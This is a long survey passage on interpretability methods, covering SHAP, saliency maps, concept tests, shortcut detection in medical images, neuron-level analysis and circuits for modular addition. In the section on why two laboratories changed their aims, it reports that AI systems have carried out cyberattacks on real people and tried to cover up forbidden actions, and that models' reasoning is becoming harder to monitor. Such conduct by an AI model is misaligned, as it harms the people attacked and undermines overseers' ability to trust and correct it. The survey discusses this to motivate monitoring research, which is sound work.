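They propose setting v(A) to 1 if fixing the inputs in A guarantees the answer, and to 0 otherwise. In their example, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In the two-input network at (4, 1), neither number guarantees a yes without the other, so each scores 0.5, which still doesn't show that the network compares them. When Létoffé and colleagues ranked inputs by both kinds of score, the average overlap between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

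That may be too sweeping. A score of 0 for x1 is correct as a measure of average contribution, but people often use SHAP to find out what could change a particular output, and for that purpose the score is wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found similarly mixed results when it compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect, at about 0.26 to 0.28, and had no significant correlation with its direction.

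When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as a person's height and leg length do, training can produce equally good models that rely mainly on one or the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can order every such pair, reflect which input each model relies on more, and stay the same across models.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

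A more basic worry is that some heat maps hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

Plain gradient maps changed when the weights in the network's layers were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the last layer that still keeps track of position in the image. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures by discarding negative gradients as it works back through the layers, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized,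 although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the map retains features of the image itself.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned what each digit looks like. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so this failure is hard to spot by eye.

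Defenders of the methods replied that the test has flaws. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when an image contains a single object, a random network may respond to that object too. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily mean the method is at fault. They built tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. One used pairs of pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained ones.

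Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. A method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. And when only the later layers are random, the earlier ones still filter out the same parts of the image, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In their tests, guided backpropagation maps also predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than plain gradient maps did.

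These two replies give reasons not to reject some methods outright, but neither is an argument against requiring an explanation to depend on the network. The test is useful for catching methods that fail this requirement, but passing it proves little. Researchers still use it as one check among several, as in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026).

In one of the best-known successes of these methods, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be a shortcut. Several years later, in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map had highlighted the watermark because the network used it or merely because it stood out. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a watermark; in the second, half of each did; and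 in the third, none did.

Networks trained on the first version did rely on the watermark: their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92 to 79 per cent on images where watermarks were equally common in both classes. But all five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, gave a visible watermark about twice the average importance whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

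*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a more encouraging experiment with plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues did not test. A network was trained on images of cars and cats, with a small white square in the corner of every car image and none of the cat images. It was 98 per cent accurate on marked images and 63 per cent on clean ones. On marked images, the gradient map peaked at the square 96 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM every time. On clean images, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for gradients. The result for clean images is more convincing, since the corner contained nothing conspicuous. However, the square perfectly separated cars from cats in training, which makes this shortcut easier to detect than one that holds for 80 per cent of dogs.

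Planted shortcuts are valuable because real images have no record of what the network used. Researchers can score a map by how well it matches a box drawn around a tumour, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* notes that this penalises a map that correctly shows a network relying on the background. The main alternative is to delete the pixels the map scores highest and see how quickly the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them and which class's score the researchers track.

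### Testing for a concept

Even a faithful heat map shows only where the network responds. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the network might be responding to stripes, to the colour of the coat or to the shape of the animal. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 that tests for a particular concept. It is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors, and works as follows:

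1. A person collects images that show the concept, such as striped patterns, and a set of random images for comparison.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one hidden layer.
3. It finds the straight boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector.
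4. For each zebra photograph, it calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra".
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the step would raise it.

Repeating the procedure with different random images shows whether the result is stable or due to chance. In effect, TCAV takes the slope with respect to a concept people already understand instead of a pixel, and the result applies to a whole class of images.

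Kim and colleagues also applied their concept test to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. For the most severe grade, the concepts with high scores largely matched the signs doctors use. For the mild grade, the network also responded to a sign more typical of the next grade up, which was consistent with its tendency to rate mild cases as too severe.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and found examples for, and those examples may also share some other property. Suppose someone tests the two-input network for the concept "both numbers are large", using pairs in which both are at least 3, with all 25 inputs for comparison. The numbers in these pairs are never more than 1 apart, so h1 and h2 are low for all of them. The concept vector therefore points towards low h1 and h2, and represents closeness instead of size. The TCAV score for "yes" is 0, which makes large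 numbers seem to count against a yes, even though adding the same amount to both numbers never changes the answer.

### Changing an image until the answer flips

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different answer. The two-input network's answer for (4, 1) changes to no if x1 falls to 2 or x2 rises to 3. Both changes bring the numbers closer together, which suggests that the gap between them matters. Under the rule "x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at least 1", the answer would instead change to no if x1 fell to 1 or x2 fell to 0. Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish two rules that have identical Shapley scores.

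The smallest change to a photograph that flips the network's answer is usually a scattering of pixel changes too faint to see. Researchers therefore make the change with a generative model, a network trained to produce images, so that the altered version still looks like a real photograph. Ideally the model changes only one attribute, such as the darkness of a mole. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue that this method suits medical images because the relevant information often lies in texture and structure, which a highlighted region doesn't describe.

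The generative model that produces a counterfactual image may change several things at once, including some that the classifier ignores. A person also has to notice the differences and name them. The image is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses that researchers can check by altering one thing at a time.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays and skin images

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) combined all of these steps. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The positive images in their training data typically came from one source and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis.

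DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 positive images from publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image borders and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. The researchers then trained generative models to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The models changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they often added or removed the letters and altered the borders too. The classifiers reliably gave these altered images the opposite diagnosis.

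Editing the X-rays by hand provided the decisive evidence. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region up to the top border also raised the odds, apparently because patients' positions differed between the sources. The swaps show that the networks used the letters. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a heat map might have highlighted the letters even if the networks had not used them, because they stand out against the dark background.

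Testing a network on data from another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient position also existed in the Spanish data, so it could have improved the results there too. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Treatment can also leave a shortcut in the image. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can find many of these patients by detecting the tube. Its accuracy is then a poor measure of how well it would work on patients who still need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell on two large X-ray collections after images with drains were removed. It also cites pen marks as a shortcut in skin images, where doctors may have drawn around a suspicious mole.

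In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later audited five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes in skin images. A generative model produced two versions of each image, one that a classifier scored as more likely to be melanoma and one that it scored as less likely. Dermatologists then described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

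Such an audit lists properties that affect the network's answer, but it does not show how the network combines them or whether the list is complete. DREAM, a 2024 method described in an abstract on a Stanford publications page, estimates how much of a network's performance the identified signals explain. In networks that predict a patient's demographic attribute from a medical image, those signals could explain about 42 per cent of performance in dermatology and 15 per cent in radiology.

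## Can a network be read neuron by neuron?

A heat map shows where in an image a network responds, and a concept test shows whether it responds to a concept someone has already thought of. Researchers often look at a network's neurons one at a time to find out what it has learned without guessing first. They run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that make a particular neuron most active, and look for what those inputs have in common.

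Neuroscientists have long studied brains in a similar way, by recording from single cells. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a reason to try it on artificial networks. Each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before, so those outputs may well be meaningful quantities for the next step. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that people can't easily read. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions, and neurons or combinations of them are the variables.

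The method works well on the two-input network from the earlier sections, which outputs yes when two whole numbers differ by at least 2. Its hidden neuron h1 is most active for (4, 0) and is above zero exactly when x1 is larger than x2. Anyone who looked through the inputs that activate h1 would soon notice this pattern.

### Neurons with several jobs

Many neurons in larger networks seemed to have no single description. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) recounts that one of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers can't tell from the activation of such a neuron, which they call polysemantic, whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

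The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them with overlapping sets of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature switches on two of them. The six possible pairs can represent six features. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it will seem to respond to three unrelated things. The next layer can still detect a feature when both of its neurons are on.

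This arrangement fails when two features are present at once. If one feature uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses 1 and 3, then all three neurons are on, so the feature that uses 2 and 3 seems to be present too. Larger layers have more room to avoid such mistakes. With 512 neurons, more than 43,000 features can each have a set of three neurons that shares at most one neuron with any other set, so any two features can appear together without confusion. Superposition is still plausible only if most features are absent most of the time, as cats and cars are absent from most photographs.

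Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways polysemanticity can arise, including one that can occur even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. Suppose a layer stores two features, A and B, as A + B in one neuron and A − B in another. Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of the two activations is exactly A. The features don't overlap, but they also don't line up with individual neurons.

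### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the natural units of a network are combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these combinations. It receives a list of activations, x, from one place in the original network and calculates how active each entry in a large dictionary of features is:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

Here W, b and c are numbers set by training, and g is usually the function max(0, z). The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary entries, each of which is a direction dᵢ of length 1:

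x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which leaves most features at zero for any one input. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

In the four-neuron layer, a feature that uses neurons 1 and 2 produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). Describing these activations with a separate dictionary entry for each neuron takes two entries with a total activity of 2. A single entry that points equally along both neurons can describe them with an activity of only about 1.41, so training favours the single entry, which correctly matches the single feature. Anthropic used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than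 4,000 features.

The same arithmetic can lead the autoencoder to merge two things that the network keeps separate. If neurons 1 and 2 have separate jobs but usually fire together in the training texts, a single entry for both still incurs a smaller penalty than two entries. Learned features have other faults. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, and a general feature, such as "starts with S", may fail to activate on a word that has a more specific feature of its own.

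Some of the activation always remains unexplained. Even with a perfect dictionary, the penalty makes the reconstruction too weak. With λ at 0.2, the best activity in the example is 1.31 instead of 1.41. Some later designs avoid this error by fixing the number of active features, but other errors remain. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online posts, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when one layer's activations are replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

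A perfect reconstruction would still describe only the contents of one layer. It would not show how the network calculated those contents or what the next layer does with them.

### Circuits made of neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Their evidence comes mostly from language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to this running total. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part contains the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the running total.

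*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned features as parts of circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable step. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, on a simple grammar task, making verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers" it should prefer "like" to "likes".

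They scored each neuron by its contribution to m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average activation. Their measure of success was:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving everything else running. If the circuit contains all the relevant neurons, the score should then be near zero.

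About 200 neurons came close to perfect results on both tests, and circuits of learned features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they measured the sum that the neurons jointly add to the running total, rather than each neuron's own activation. Each number in that sum mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, so the individual numbers have no special meaning. Circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution.

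The 200 neurons only determine which of two verb forms the model chooses. The other neurons, held at their average values, still supply whatever all the test sentences have in common. But Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as going from the city to the state, and they could change the model's answer by altering those groups.

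### The cat-and-car neuron again

The dispute became widely known in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that on the new reading, the most famous example, the cat-and-car neuron, responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If that is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in other objects, and respond less to cats and cars when the V is missing.

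Another classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

Cammarata proposes that most neurons that appear polysemantic developed through what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that its inputs were unrelated.

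This differs from superposition in a testable way. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after later improvements in network design, with no change in size or training data.

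*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another network that classifies photographs. It compared single neurons with principal components, the directions across many neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, before the design improvements that Cammarata credits, so both results could be right. If so, whether a network is readable would depend on its design, and nobody could assume that an older network already in use is readable.

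Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Each neuron in this kind of model computes two weighted sums of its inputs. One sum acts as a gate, which is nearly closed when the sum is negative, and the other can make the activation positive or negative. A neuron that responds to ships when positive and to cooking when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each, although the neuron as a whole would count as polysemantic.

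Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the number. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and texts about steam engines. The comparison with older figures is also rough. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model, weaker tools and a different standard.

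### Testing written descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study that Goodfire published in November, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer of such a model form many groups, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first asked how many neuron activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent, but Bushnaq points out that the same rise is more serious in a good model than in a poor one, because each further improvement is harder to get. Still, the result makes neurons easier to describe, because a description that covers a neuron's strong activations covers most of its effect.

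They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single group, which they call a mode, or one mode with far more effect than the rest. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Judging a neuron by its role instead of by the topics that activate it makes sense if the aim is to explain the network. It also gives researchers more freedom, because a vague enough role can unite almost anything. Tigges and colleagues therefore had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted anything:

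- **Detection.** A second model, which saw only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 per cent accurate when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The second model estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these estimates in place of a switched-off neuron recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, for strong activations.
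- **Writing new inputs.** From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. The description "text about ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random text very well, even if the neuron didn't respond to any other ship. Simulation is harder because the description has to give the strength of the response at each word, and about a quarter of the repairable damage remained on that test. The new texts are good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but they don't show that it identifies everything.

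Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the running total as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a version of Llama adds the name "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the writer of the fourth Gospel. Someone who compared only the two texts would call this neuron polysemantic. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

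Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector. If that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired.

They also tested two other reasons researchers had for abandoning neurons. The first was that the same concept might be represented differently from layer to layer, but when they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This was true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

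Neurons also have practical uses. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

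### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's figure for how many activations matter came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the same thing in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). For each model, inneratom-ai found the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

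Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed far more of them. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
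|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one per second. A complete explanation therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every item in it is easy to read. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately. The circuit described by Arora and colleagues can have only 200 neurons because it accounts for one difference in the output rather than the whole prediction.

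inneratom-ai also questions how sparse Goodfire's own model is. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's procedure, instead of 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed down to 12 per cent.

Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, with their strongest activations on only a few different tokens, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. For two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering program. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of the apparent selectivity in these two models came from the sorting. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less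 on which token it is.

### From named parts to an algorithm

Other critics doubted how much Cammarata's essay had established. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

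The November studies answer part of Potts's criticism, because they used interventions to test what the essay had mostly supported with examples, but they don't answer Hilton's. Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent don't conflict, because they measure different things. Someone could accurately name nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the network does with them.

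Suppose a researcher labels the two-input network's neurons "x1 is larger" (h1) and "x2 is larger" (h2). These labels correctly predict whether each neuron is active for all 25 inputs, so they would get a perfect score for detection, but they don't determine the network's answer. The label "x1 is larger" applies to both (3, 1) and (2, 1), yet the network outputs yes for the first and no for the second, because its answer depends on the size of the gap. Labels that also gave the size of the gap would still leave out how the network combines the two neurons. A network that subtracted h2 from h1 instead of adding it would have the same neurons with the same labels, but would output no whenever x2 was larger.

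In a language model, a researcher would have to work out such combinations across dozens of layers. They would also have to work out how attention carries information between tokens, which descriptions of neurons don't cover. Olah compares these descriptions to good variable names, which make a program much easier to read, though a list of them is not the program. Researchers have recovered complete algorithms mainly from small networks trained on simple tasks. Cammarata proposes studying how neurons relate to one another as well as what each one does. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

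Another doubt concerns which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should predict what happens in new situations as well as explain familiar ones. One simple test is whether an explanation of a model's behaviour tells people more than they could learn by reading the prompt. The post suggests trying the methods on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description based on ordinary text might fail on all of these, including the cases where people most need to know what a model will do.

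### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Some of the largest research groups no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe, and that it used regular experiments to measure progress.

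Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes what models do at other levels.

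One reason is that AI systems have already behaved in unwanted ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and they can't wait for a complete account of the network. Another reason is that language models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team therefore wants methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

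These reasons concern urgency and don't show that a complete decomposition is impossible. They apply to systems that write out their reasoning and act on their own. A network that grades retinal photographs does neither and is far smaller than the models in this dispute, so these reasons do little to weaken the case for trying to decompose it completely.

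## Has any learned rule been recovered in full?

Researchers who study circuits trace the connections between a network's parts to learn how they combine to produce an answer. Nobody has recovered the whole decision rule of a large network this way, but several groups have nearly done so for small networks trained on arithmetic. Their best-studied task is modular addition.

### Adding on a clock

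Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after 9 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add as if on a clock with 113 hours. It had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network had 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it was almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

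Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 + 5, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The wrapping needs no extra step, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same direction. The network then scores every possible answer c:

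score of c = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The right answer gets the highest score, but neighbouring answers score nearly as high. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network deals with this by doing the same addition on several circles at once, each with a different angle per step. The table adds a second circle on which each hour is 150 degrees.

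| Answer c | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° per hour | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 150° per hour | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

With one circle, 2 beats its nearest rival by only 0.13. With two, it wins by 1. The trained network used five circles.

Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the error rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change.

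The network first memorised its training pairs and did badly on all others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the general method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, which they could not have learned from the network's answers alone.

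Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but their account had gaps. The other 79 neurons didn't fit the formulas as well. More importantly, the identities require multiplication, while a neuron only adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. They had shown the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons computed one from the other.

### One algorithm or two?

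In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked at what happens when a network can't use attention to multiply. They trained two similar transformers on a clock with 59 hours, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave both numbers equal attention. They concluded that the ordinary network used the method above, which they named Clock, and that the other used a different one, which they named Pizza.

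The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoint of every such pair is on the line that runs from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

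This fails for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some nearly are, and the network's score for the right answer was lower for those pairs, as the Pizza method predicts. The network compensated by using several circles. With only one circle it was 32.8 per cent accurate, and with three it was 91.4 per cent accurate.

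Later work disputed that these were two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) described both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as midpoints would. Moisescu-Pareja's team concluded that the pure Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

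If they are right, the best-known recovery of a learned algorithm got one step wrong. Its findings about the angles and the cosine scores still hold, and the ablations mainly tested those. The ablations gave much weaker evidence about how the network combined the two numbers.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons in a Pizza network do their part. Each neuron has its own direction, φ, on the circle. It is active when the midpoint lies on its side of the centre, and it raises the scores of answers near twice its own angle. The directions are spread fairly evenly, so adding up the neurons' effects approximates an integral:

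∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

The integral runs once around the circle. Here t is the angle of the candidate answer, and s is half the angle of a + b, which points toward the midpoint or directly away from it. The neurons therefore double the midpoint's angle without multiplying. For 9 + 5, they turn 210 degrees into 420, the position of 2 o'clock. Yip and colleagues used this to prove a limit on the neurons' error without running every input, and they found the same pattern in 150 other networks.

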